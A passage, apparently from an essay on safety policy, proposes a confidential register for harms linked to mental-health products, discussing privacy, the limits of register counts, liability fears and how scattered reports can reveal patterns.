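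| What the company or a clinician did next | Others can learn from the response |

The form should not ask for a name or a full transcript unless the person agrees to further contact. A description of an unusual delusion could identify someone even without a name, so staff would need to edit the text before publishing it.

Reports to a register, like formal complaints about therapy, can't show how common a harm is. Several people may report the same case, and a television story could double the number of reports in a week. Companies also have reason to fear that honest reports will be used against them in lawsuits. The US partly addresses this fear in aviation by letting pilots report safety problems confidentially and giving them some protection from penalties. That protection would be harder to justify for a company that had ignored repeated warnings.

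The register's main use would be to find patterns nobody had thought to look for. Suppose five clinicians in different cities each report a patient who stopped sleeping after using the same "energy" meditation. Each case would look like bad luck to the clinician who saw it, but the five together would give the developer reason to withdraw the exercise while outside clinicians investigated, and to add a question about sleep to everyone's next check-in.
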